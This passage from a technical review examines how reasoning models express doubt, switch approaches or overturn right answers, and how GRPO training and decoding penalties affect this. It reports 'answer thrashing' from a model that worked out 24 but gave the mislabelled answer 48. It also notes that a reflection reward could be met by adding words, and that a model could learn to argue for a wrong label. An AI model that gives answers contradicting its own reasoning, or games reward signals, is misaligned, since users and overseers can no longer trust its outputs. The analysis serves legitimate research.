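| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large only on CSQA, where it also appears among traces with right answers. At a cutoff of 0.5, 12.5% of the premature traces in that group had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the gradual ones.

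Some of the flaws may not be real. In the paper's main example, the question is which idea James might not like. In the trace, the model notes that James would probably favour option D, then answers A. Gai and colleagues say this answer contradicts the reasoning, but the model should reject an option that James favours.

This measure can't identify right answers that a model later abandoned, because it compares each forced answer with the model's final answer, not the right one. If a model gave the right answer, 41, at the first nine points and 47 at the last two, the correlation would be 0.67, and the trace would count as a gradual growth in confidence. Premature confidence and needless doubt also need opposite remedies. Making a model surer of its early steps might help it keep 41, but would also make it more likely to keep an early wrong answer.

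### Does "wait" report uncertainty, or is it a habit?

Written doubt seems to reflect a model's uncertainty only in part. It is more common where a model is unsure, but a single "wait" is weak evidence of uncertainty at that point, and models also write it long after an answer has settled.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied the largest models in this research, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes to predict which multiple-choice option each model would finally choose. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probes could often predict the choice near the start of the trace, well before another language model could predict it from the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, R1's probe and the text-based predictions improved at about the same rate, so R1's written reasoning seemed to track a choice that was still forming.

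Boppana and colleagues then looked for places where the models backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation, and found fewer in traces where the probe was confident throughout. But this correlation is across whole questions, and differences in question difficulty could produce it, since harder questions could make the probe less certain and backtracking more common. For individual steps, results were mixed on whether the probe's prediction shifted when the model wrote that it was reconsidering.

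A more precise comparison measures confidence just before and after the model expresses doubt. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes such a test for models that reason about images. The test cuts the trace just before a word such as "wait" and again at the end of the sentence that follows, holds the answer fixed, and asks the model for its confidence at each cut. If the model already doubted the answer, its confidence should be low at the first cut. If its confidence drops only at the second, writing the doubt may have created the uncertainty. The test relies on stated confidence, though, which may differ from what a probe of the model's internal states would find.

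Much written doubt comes too late to affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it to answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces. The model's confidence usually jumped in a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came 13 to 23% of the way through the trace for the Gemma model and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. The models kept hedging and rechecking after the jump, with almost no effect on the final answer.

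To test this, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. When they altered numbers before the jump and made the model answer at that point, it still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they altered numbers only after the jump, it did so in 95%. But they kept only traces in which reasoning had made the model much more confident in the right answer, which excludes those where it ends up abandoning that answer, the cases where late doubt does the most damage. The reasoning after the jump may also have been a real check on the answer even when it didn't change it.

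Training affects how well the word "wait" predicts a rise in the probability of the right answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one trained on about 800,000 examples and the other, s1.1-32B, on only about 1,000. Before the main jump in the probability of the right answer, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the other model. Yet a "wait" from the model with more training was about four times as likely to precede a large increase in that probability. The smaller training set seems to have taught s1.1-32B to write "wait" but not when to use it. The words associated with wrong answers were nearly the same across three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so training probably matters more here than size.

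Other evidence suggests that doubt isn't just decoration. Von Recum and colleagues found that models express more of it right after someone inserts an error into their trace. It also helps models state their confidence accurately. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked six reasoning models how likely their answers were to be right. They were better calibrated than their conventional counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The tables give identical figures for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B on every test, so one set is presumably a copying error. Without it, the count would be 27 of 30.)

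Yoon and colleagues then edited the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model answer again. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the results were:

| Trace | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
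| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than before. Removing the alternatives and backtracking worsened both its calibration and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, even though accuracy stayed the same. This edit left only the text that supported the final answer, which would be expected to make the model overconfident. But when the researchers added doubt by appending "Wait" to make the model reason for longer, its calibration did not consistently improve.

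## What in training could reward doubt and switching?

Rewarding a model only for its final answer doesn't penalise needless doubt, so the model can keep checking and switching as long as this doesn't make it less accurate. On average, such a reward doesn't teach needless doubt either, but other parts of training do encourage it. The standard algorithm has a flaw that favours long wrong responses, and a mistake in the answer key can directly reward a model for abandoning a right answer.

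Reinforcement learning can build on a habit the base model already has. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Some of the base model's responses already contained "wait" and "aha", and one included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection didn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

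### One advantage for the whole rollout

GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each problem and compares their rewards. With an outcome reward, rollout i gets a reward Rᵢ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

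Suppose a model makes four attempts at one problem:

| Rollout | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and direct | 1,000 | 1 | +1 |
| Right after many switches | 4,000 | 1 | +1 |
| Right answer reached, then overturned | 4,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong throughout | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1.

In the rollout with many switches, the model may have dropped three approaches that contributed nothing before it found one that worked. GRPO reinforces every "alternatively" along the way as strongly as the steps that solved the problem. In the overturned rollout, the model may have reasoned perfectly for the first 1,000 tokens. GRPO penalises those tokens as much as the sentence that abandoned the correct answer.

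These mistakes tend to cancel out. The sound opening of the overturned rollout may be almost the same text as the opening of the direct one, in which case that text gets −1 in one rollout and +1 in the other. Liu and colleagues show that when the only reward comes at the end, the future reward from any token is the whole reward. Giving all tokens the same credit is therefore correct on average.

Suppose an unrealistically large group of 1,000 rollouts, where the model switches approach at some point in its trace in half of them and stays in the other half. If 60% of the rollouts in each half succeed, a right rollout has an advantage of +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. The 500 rollouts with a switch include 300 right ones and 200 wrong ones, so the total push towards switching is 300 × 0.82 − 200 × 1.22, which is zero apart from rounding. The total push towards staying is also zero, so the model's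 tendency to switch doesn't change.

If switching instead raised the success rate to 70% and staying lowered it to 50%, the totals would be about +102 for switching and −102 for staying. Swapping the success rates would swap the totals. Given enough rollouts, GRPO makes switching more likely where it helps and less likely where it harms.

Groups in real training runs are much smaller, often 8 or 16 rollouts, and each rollout gets a single score for thousands of tokens. The training signal for any one "wait" is therefore mostly noise. Models are slow to learn which doubts are useful, especially since small models overturn a right answer in only a few percent of traces.

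There is some evidence that penalising sound steps in wrong rollouts does little damage. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, calculated advantages in the usual way but then trained on only the right rollouts or only the wrong ones. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 55.3% |
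| Right and wrong rollouts | 36.4% | 54.4% |
| Wrong rollouts only | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Right rollouts only | 34.0% | 49.2% |

Training on only wrong rollouts worked about as well as normal training, which suggests that blanket penalties didn't teach the models to avoid good openings. But the experiment measured accuracy, so it can't show whether the models became quicker to abandon a good approach and made up for it elsewhere.

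### Does an outcome reward pay for hedging?

An outcome reward reinforces doubt only to the extent that doubt produces right answers. Kang and colleagues found that, for most models, final answers are slightly more accurate than first candidate answers, so a model that keeps going after its first answer gets slightly more reward. The extra tokens don't reduce its reward unless it reaches the token limit before answering, in which case it gets none.

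An outcome reward reinforces useful checking but doesn't penalize useless checking. A model gets the same reward whether it confirms a right answer once or five times.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that responses grow during training mainly because GRPO spreads credit evenly over all tokens and then scales it by length, rather than because the model is learning to reflect, as DeepSeek had suggested. They also show that, under common simplifying assumptions, GRPO is equivalent to repeatedly fine-tuning a model towards its own correct rollouts and away from its incorrect ones. On GSM8K and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, such fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO.

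This helps explain how detours survive, since a model trained to imitate its own successes also imitates the detours in them. But spreading credit evenly across a response can't by itself make responses longer. As the example with 1,000 rollouts shows, a detour that doesn't affect success is, on average, neither reinforced nor discouraged. If training favours length for its own sake, the scaling must be responsible.

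Outcome rewards can also accompany the opposite failure, answering before gathering enough evidence. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (November 2026), Sin, Feng and colleagues trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on tasks where an agent has to gather evidence before answering. In one task, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift a cup or name its answer. After two lifts that don't reveal the object, a guess is right half the time, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct answer based on evidence.

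The untrained models often guessed even after writing that several cups were still possible. Training them with an outcome reward, using either GRPO or an older algorithm called PPO, lowered their average accuracy. When Sin and colleagues instead rewarded each step according to whether the evidence was already sufficient, the share of answers given too early fell from 76–87% to 44–46%.

This makes it hard to argue that outcome rewards push models towards doubt in general. However, the outcome reward in these tasks shrank with every step the agent took, so it penalized hesitation, which the reward in a typical mathematics run doesn't do.

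### The length bias

GRPO doesn't use the advantage as it stands. It first divides each token's contribution by the number of tokens in the rollout. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this favours short rollouts among the right ones and long rollouts among the wrong ones. They proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which replaces the length of the rollout with a constant and leaves out the division by the standard deviation. For the four rollouts above, the relative push on each token is:

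| Rollout | Tokens | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and direct | 1,000 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Right after many switches | 4,000 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Right answer reached, then overturned | 4,000 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Wrong throughout | 1,000 | −1 | −0.5 |

(Only the comparisons within a column matter, because the constant in Dr. GRPO is arbitrary.)

Under GRPO, each token in the long wrong rollout, including the "wait" that overturned the right answer, gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in the short one. Rollouts that overturn a right answer are often long because the model first reaches that answer and then abandons it. The length bias therefore weakens the one signal that discourages overturning.

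The bias encourages more writing when the trace will end in a wrong answer and less when it will end in a right one. Suppose a model has reached the right answer and will finish with it whether it stops now, at 1,000 tokens, or checks for another 3,000. Each token gets +1 if the model stops and +0.25 if it keeps checking. If the trace will end in a wrong answer either way, each token gets −1 if the model stops and −0.25 if it continues.

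The length bias therefore explains long wrong responses, but it explains switching only indirectly, because a model can also lengthen a failing trace by repeating the same calculation. When a trace already contains a right answer, the bias discourages further checking. It could still cause needless doubt if the model can't tell failing traces from successful ones and applies habits learned on the former to the latter, but this is speculation.

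To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses got longer as the reward rose, but only the GRPO responses kept growing after the reward began to level off. On five sets of test problems, the two trained models were about equally accurate, but the Dr. GRPO model's wrong responses were much shorter. The researchers measured length but didn't count switches, so the model may have switched less or just rambled less.

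In 2025, Liu and colleagues found this bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, even though the PPO formula doesn't divide by length. They suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length.

Later work suggests that the bias has a modest effect on accuracy. Mu and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the bias. This should be a sensitive test, because the bias pushes in only one direction when all the rollouts are wrong or all are right. Removing it changed accuracy on AIME 2024 from 35.0% to 33.2% for training on wrong rollouts and from 34.0% to 33.7% for training on right ones. They also tested each model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. If the bias had made the models depend on very long responses, the limit should have lowered accuracy less in the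 models trained without it. But with or without the bias, the limit lowered accuracy by about 5 points after training on wrong rollouts and just under 4 after training on right ones.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, 2026) argue that the bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong rollouts contribute about equally to each update, so the two effects roughly balance. They find it more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that discards more tokens from wrong rollouts than from right ones, so the preference for short right responses dominates. When they trained the same vision-language model with each algorithm under the same conditions, its responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

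After the bias was removed from GSPO, responses grew faster during training and accuracy improved. Some of the growth must therefore have other causes, and the simplest explanation is that longer reasoning helped the models get more answers right.

### Why developers keep traces full of checking

Most reasoning models learn partly by imitating traces, and the choice of traces gives developers another reason to preserve doubt. Kang and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of reflection in the training data. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times, and made six versions of the data by cutting each trace at one of its first six candidate answers. The original model then wrote a final response from the cut. The later the cut, the more often the model went back over an answer before finishing.

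Each of the six versions contained 28 million tokens. Traces with more reflections are longer, so the version cut at the sixth answer covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the version cut at the first. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version and tested them on the same five sets of mathematics problems as before.

Among models trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, those trained on six candidate answers were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on one, despite training on half as many problems. More accurate first candidate answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Text after the first answer accounted for the remaining 0.3 and took an extra 5,636 tokens per response.

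So the reflections made the models better at solving problems on the first try but barely better at fixing mistakes. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections often contain a different solution to the problem, which exposes the model to more approaches. Repetition may also help, as the model could learn more from several passes over one problem than from a single pass over two.

Either way, a developer who wants an accurate model has good reason to keep these traces, and training on them also teaches the model to imitate the checking. In nearly all of them, the first candidate answer was already right and the model rechecked it anyway. Kang and colleagues, like most developers, kept only traces with a right final answer. The training data therefore contains many examples of doubt about a right answer and none in which that doubt led to a wrong final answer.

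Kang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on traces that contain repairs teaches useful doubt, and found no clear effect. They used about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace with a repair and a trace that was right from the first answer on, and varied the share of problems represented by the trace with a repair from 0% to 100%. The rate at which the fine-tuned models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model, with no trend in either. Accuracy also didn't improve.

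Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two further models that Kang and colleagues examined. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one. The gain from reasoning after the first answer rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. That gain is a net figure, so the models could have both corrected more wrong first answers and abandoned more right ones, with the two changes cancelling out.

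### A reward for writing "wait"

At least one group of researchers, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), explicitly rewarded reflection. In *REA-RL*, they wanted to shorten the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A common method is to reward short responses, but this can remove reflection altogether. In their example, the original model reflected eight times on a grade-school problem. After training with a length reward, it used 103 tokens, didn't reflect at all and made a mistake.

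They therefore added a reflection reward that depends on how often four words occur: "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". If D is the number of these words divided by the number of tokens in the rollout, with closely clustered words counting once, the reward is

R = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

where D₀.₂ is the level that separates the lowest 20% of rollouts in the training data from the rest. A rollout above this level gets 0, one at half the level gets −0.5, and one with none of the words gets −1. The formula never gives a bonus for extra reflection. It only penalises rollouts with unusually little, which Deng and colleagues chose so as not to encourage overthinking.

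The penalty is still large. A right answer earns 1, plus up to 1 more for being short compared with the other rollouts in its group. The shortest right rollout therefore earns 2 if it contains enough of the four words, but only 1 if it contains none. The longest right rollout also earns 1 if it has enough of the words, so a model that goes straight to the right answer without any sign of doubt does no better than one that takes the longest route.

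The formula doesn't distinguish between correcting a wrong answer, abandoning a right one, and using a stray "but" in the middle of an explanation. A model could therefore meet the requirement by adding words without reflecting. But Deng and colleagues report that the length reward alone lowered accuracy substantially and that adding the reflection reward prevented this. When they also trained the model on copies of its rollouts cut off after the first right answer, its responses became 36% shorter without losing accuracy. Some reflection therefore seems worth protecting, at least in a model rewarded for short responses.

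### Do hard problems teach too much doubt?

One hypothesis is that models learn to revise readily because they train on hard problems, and that this lowers their accuracy on easy ones. A problem gives GRPO no training signal if its rollouts are all right or all wrong, since every advantage is then zero. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each problem in two popular training sets, only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong rollouts. The training signal therefore comes only from problems that the model sometimes fails, where a first answer has a fair chance of being wrong.

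Suppose a model learns to overturn 5% of its right first answers and correct 20% of its wrong ones. By the break-even formula, this habit raises accuracy by 12.5 points on hard problems, where 30% of first answers are right, and lowers it by almost 4 points on easy problems, where 95% are right. If most training problems are hard and the model can't tell them from easy ones, it would do best in training by revising readily on all of them.

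This argument is weaker for easy problems that the model sometimes gets wrong. If 15 of 16 rollouts are right and the model overturns the correct answer in the other, that rollout has an advantage of −3.9, while each of the right ones has +0.26. GRPO reacts especially strongly to a rare failure because it divides by the standard deviation. Training should therefore correct doubt that leads to wrong answers on easy problems, if the training set contains enough of them. It wouldn't correct doubt that only wastes tokens, because when all 16 answers are right, every rollout has an advantage of zero.

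The evidence is indirect. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easier problems. Deng and colleagues found that about 37% of the tokens in a trace came after the first right answer on three easier test sets, compared with 17% on two harder ones. Both results fit the idea that training doesn't penalize extra checking. Neither shows that the checking lowers accuracy, and the difference Deng and colleagues found could arise simply because a check of the same length takes up a larger share of a shorter trace.

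The training data also affects how long responses become. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a vision-language model with GSPO on mixed science questions, and its responses got shorter. When they added mathematics problems that required more complex reasoning, its responses got longer. But longer responses don't necessarily contain more revisions, and the mathematics problems differed from the science questions in more than difficulty. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* counted revisions directly and found no increase over training, though its small models had little room to revise.

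One direct test would be to train separate copies of a model on easy problems, hard problems, and a mixture of both, then count how often each copy abandons correct answers to new easy problems. If the hypothesis is correct, the copy trained only on hard problems should do this most often, and adding easy problems to the training should reduce it.

### When the answer key is wrong

The arguments so far assume that the reward goes to the right answer. If the answer key contains a mistake, an outcome reward encourages the model to abandon a right answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes what this can look like, and calls the behaviour "answer thrashing".

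In the published example, the model calculates the area of a triangle during training. It repeatedly gets 24 cm², but writes 48 each time it tries to state the answer. Its output includes remarks about the error, such as "I keep writing 48 by accident", and at one point attributes it to a demon. The model then derives 24 once more and gives 48 as its final answer.

The correct answer is 24, but training rewarded 48 because the problem was mislabelled. Anthropic often found thrashing on mislabelled problems, and thinks the wrong label created a conflict between an answer the model had memorised and the one it was working out.

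GRPO's arithmetic shows how such a conflict could develop, if Anthropic's training assigns credit similarly. Suppose the correct answer is 24 but the label is 48, and the model answers 24 in 15 of 16 rollouts and 48 in the other. The rollout that ends in 48 gets an advantage of +3.9, and the other 15 get −0.26 each. If the model derived 24 in that rollout before writing 48, training strongly reinforces the whole sequence, including the correct derivation and the wrong answer that contradicts it.

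Anthropic's researchers also traced the model's wrong answer, 48, to a feature (a pattern of internal activity) that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. A second tool, which describes internal states in words, produced "the standard answer is 48" for a token in the problem. The wrong answer was therefore available before the model started solving the problem.

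This distinguishes thrashing from the overturning in the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, where the model gave a bad argument for 47 and its final answer matched the conclusion of its reasoning. In the triangle example, the model gives no argument for 48 and concludes that it is wrong just before giving it as the answer. A user who saw only the final answer would get a number that the model had repeatedly worked out to be wrong.

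Anthropic revised its explanation in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Thrashing also occurred on things like variable names in code, where the model kept writing one name while trying to write another, so wrong labels aren't always the cause. Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause it. The model usually recovered and gave the right response, but occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as a blank list.

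Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was around 70% less frequent in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. The company saw none in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to be noticeable in real use of either model. Small open models overturn right answers hundreds of times as often, so visible thrashing is unlikely to explain much of that. But a wrong label could also affect a model without causing thrashing. A model that learned to produce a plausible argument for 48 would earn the same reward, and a search for thrashing would miss it.

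## Can switching be held back while the model is writing?

If training leaves a model too quick to switch or recheck, developers can still restrain it while it writes by lowering the probability of certain words or inserting text into the trace. Discouraging switches has mostly produced small gains in accuracy, and the one study with much larger gains is unreliable. Discouraging repeated checks cuts token use by up to about 30%, but it hasn't clearly made models more accurate.

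### A penalty on switch words

Wang and colleagues, who named underthinking, also proposed a remedy, the thought-switching penalty (TIP). A token's probability is proportional to e raised to a score that the model computes for it. TIP subtracts a constant, α, from the scores of words that tend to introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively". The penalty lasts for the first β tokens of each thought. If the thought began at position Ψ, the score z of a switch word at position t becomes

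z − α if t < Ψ + β, and stays z otherwise

When the model does switch, the count starts again.

Wang and colleagues settled on α = 3 and β = 600. Subtracting 3 from a score multiplies the word's weight by e⁻³, or about 0.05. If "alternatively" had a probability of 20%, its new probability is

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

Over ten such moments, the chance that the model stays with its approach rises from 11% to 88%. But a switch word that had a probability of 90% still has one of 31%, so the model can leave an approach early if it strongly favours leaving. (Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which magnifies differences between scores. If the penalty comes before the temperature, the two probabilities fall to about 0.3% and 11%.)

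In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the model stopped counting by blocks one step before reaching 41. The penalty would have made it more likely to finish. It is meant to discourage switches like that one, not the later "wait" that replaced 41 with 47.

These are the results, with 32 responses to each problem:

| Test set | Model | Accuracy without TIP | Accuracy with TIP | Switch words per response |
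|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |

(The figures come from the preprint of early 2025. In the abstract of their NeurIPS version, Wang and colleagues again report better accuracy, without numbers.)

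The tuning results give some idea of how much of this could be noise. Wang and colleagues chose α and β by testing QwQ-32B-Preview on the 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. Accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% across the 20 settings they list, and they kept the best one. With α at 3, accuracy was 35.2%, 39.3%, 38.5%, 39.8% and 37.1% as β rose from 300 to 700 in steps of 100. These ups and downs have no obvious cause, so much of the spread is probably chance. The list also has no result without the penalty, so we can't tell from it whether a typical setting helps.

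QwQ-32B-Preview's 5.8-point gain on AIME 2024 is probably real, because it is larger than the 4.6-point spread and comes from problems that were not used for tuning. The other gains are all smaller than the spread. DeepSeek-R1's one-point gain amounts to about ten more correct answers in 960 responses.

Accuracy also didn't rise most where switching fell most. QwQ-32B-Preview gained most on AIME 2024, where its switch words fell by only 14%. On GPQA Diamond they fell by 65%, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. If premature switching caused most of the errors, one would expect a larger gain from cutting it by more than half. But the test sets differ in how many wrong answers there are to fix, and some of the lost switches may have been useful.

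Wang and colleagues tried prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, but this didn't work. Its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%, and its switch words came slightly closer together. This was a weak test of persistence, though, because they also asked for concise solutions in the same prompt, which works against finishing every idea.

Sampling more responses helped DeepSeek-R1 far more than the penalty did, but it took more compute. Taking the shortest of four responses raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 to 81.4% without the penalty and 83.1% with it.

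### Good switches and bad ones

Peng and colleagues, who developed SteadyThought, and Zhang and colleagues, who developed SmartSwitch, both criticize TIP because its penalty on words applies equally to good and bad switches. Switching after a failed attempt can help. In the earlier example with two approaches, a penalty that prevented those switches would lower the model's score by six points.

TIP mostly delays switches, so it should do less harm than a permanent ban, especially since doubt seems to help models recover from errors. Under TIP, a model on a hopeless approach may write a few hundred extra tokens before the penalty ends.

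NoWait prevents the model from writing any word on a list. To build the list, its developers ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and picked out frequent words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm" (*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, 2025). The full list also includes "but", "however", "now" and "any", which have many uses besides expressing doubt.

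NoWait's original results for Qwen3-32B, as quoted in *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026), were mixed. Traces became 13 to 16% shorter. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points on AIME 2024 but fell by 0.8 on AMC 2023, 2.7 on AIME 2025 and 6.1 on GPQA Diamond. When Luo and Chen ran NoWait on the same model, it used 20% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by 2.7 points across seven test sets, with a drop of 14.4 points on one of them, AIME 2025.

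Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested NoWait on six models in *ThinkBrake*, with similar results. It saved 11 to 30% of thinking tokens and lowered average accuracy on mathematics and science by 2.4 to 5.5 points. The size of the loss is uncertain. The paper mentions 32 runs, but every NoWait score on AIME is a whole number of problems out of 30, as would happen if each model had answered each problem only once. The direction of the effect is clearer, since models scored lower with NoWait than without it in all twelve AIME comparisons.

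The other early method, *SEAL* (2025), acts on the model's internal states. It divides traces at blank lines and sorts the pieces by keyword into three kinds: ordinary working, reflection (such as pieces that start with "Wait") and transition (such as pieces that start with "Alternatively"). *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes the next step. At one layer, SEAL averages the internal states at the ends of the working pieces, and subtracts the average for reflections and transitions:

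S = average for working − average for reflection and transition

At every blank line the model writes, the software adds a multiple of S to the model's internal state, which pushes the next piece of reasoning towards ordinary working. The push is the same whether the current approach is good or bad.

Peng and colleagues ran all three methods on the same four models. These are the average changes over three mathematics sets and one of programming problems:

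| Model | TIP: accuracy (points) | TIP: tokens | SEAL: accuracy (points) | SEAL: tokens | NoWait: accuracy (points) | NoWait: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.50 | −1.3% | −1.13 | −20.8% | −2.98 | −42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.75 | −1.2% | +2.35 | −9.2% | +0.87 | −22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1.20 | −0.1% | +1.07 | −1.7% | −3.85 | −25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.05 | +0.8% | +2.75 | −10.0% | +0.80 | −17.7% |

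TIP saves almost no tokens, and its gains in accuracy are small and may be overstated. Qwen3-8B's gains come entirely from the programming problems. On the three mathematics sets, all three methods lowered its average accuracy. On the programming problems, the model scored 71.8% without any of the three methods and between 80% and 84% with each of them. TIP barely changed how much the model wrote there, so the 71.8% may be too low.

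SEAL looks better than TIP on the larger models, but it failed outside mathematics and programming. On three sets of commonsense, medical and multistep reasoning questions, SEAL lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 72.8% to 35.5% and shortened its responses by only 11%. With TIP, accuracy on the same questions stayed within 0.6 points of that of the untouched models. SEAL's drop is so large that it looks more like a fault in how the model gave its answers than worse reasoning.

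### Sending the model back

SmartSwitch, published in October 2025, tries to undo only the bad switches. It works in four steps:

1. The software watches the trace for phrases such as "alternatively".
2. When one appears, a process reward model (a separate model trained to score steps of reasoning) scores the thought that the model has just left.
3. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch, goes back to the end of the earlier thought and inserts a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea."
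4. If the score is lower, the model carries on with its new thought.

The software interrupts at most three times per problem. Zhang and colleagues tested it on QwQ-32B and on Qwen-based distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They report that accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points on AIME 2024 and by 10 to 23 points on AIME 2025. Token use on AIME 2024 ranged from 14% lower to 2% higher. Running time, including the time for scoring, fell by 14 to 35%.

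These gains would dwarf those of TIP, but they depend on the exact threshold for the score:

| Model, on AIME 2024 | Untouched accuracy | Change at threshold 0.68 (points) | At 0.69 | At 0.70 | At 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | +1.1 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | −2.2 | −12.2 | +11.2 | −12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | −3.0 | +0.3 | +7.0 | +0.3 |
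| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | −9.3 | −9.3 | +4.1 | −9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | −6.2 | −6.2 | +7.2 | −6.2 |

SmartSwitch raises average accuracy by 8 points when its threshold is 0.70, but lowers it by 5 at 0.69 and 0.71. Moving the threshold by 0.01 should affect only the few thoughts that score in between, and it's hard to see how these could account for a 13-point difference. It's even stranger that each of the five models has the same accuracy at 0.69 as at 0.71.

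Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right threshold is crucial, but it is more likely that the results are very noisy and 0.70 happened to score best on the test problems themselves. They report each accuracy as an average over 32 responses per problem. But all ten SmartSwitch scores on the two AIME exams correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, as one would expect from a single response to each. If each problem did get only one response, it is worth 3.3 points, and QwQ-32B's gain on AIME 2024 is about two problems.

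The choice of scorer matters just as much. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, the chosen 7-billion-parameter scorer raised accuracy from 20.0% to 36.7%, while a 72-billion-parameter scorer reached only 24.8%. Interrupting at every switch, up to the same limit of three, gave 18.9%. This fits the idea that sending a model back helps only if the thought was promising, but a result about one point below the 20.0% baseline is weak support.

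Zhang and colleagues also tested TIP on this model, and it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 31.3%. SmartSwitch did better than this at a threshold of 0.70 but worse at every other threshold.

### Skipping checks that rarely find errors

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) targets repeated checking rather than changes of approach. Its method estimates whether a check is worth making from how similar past checks turned out.

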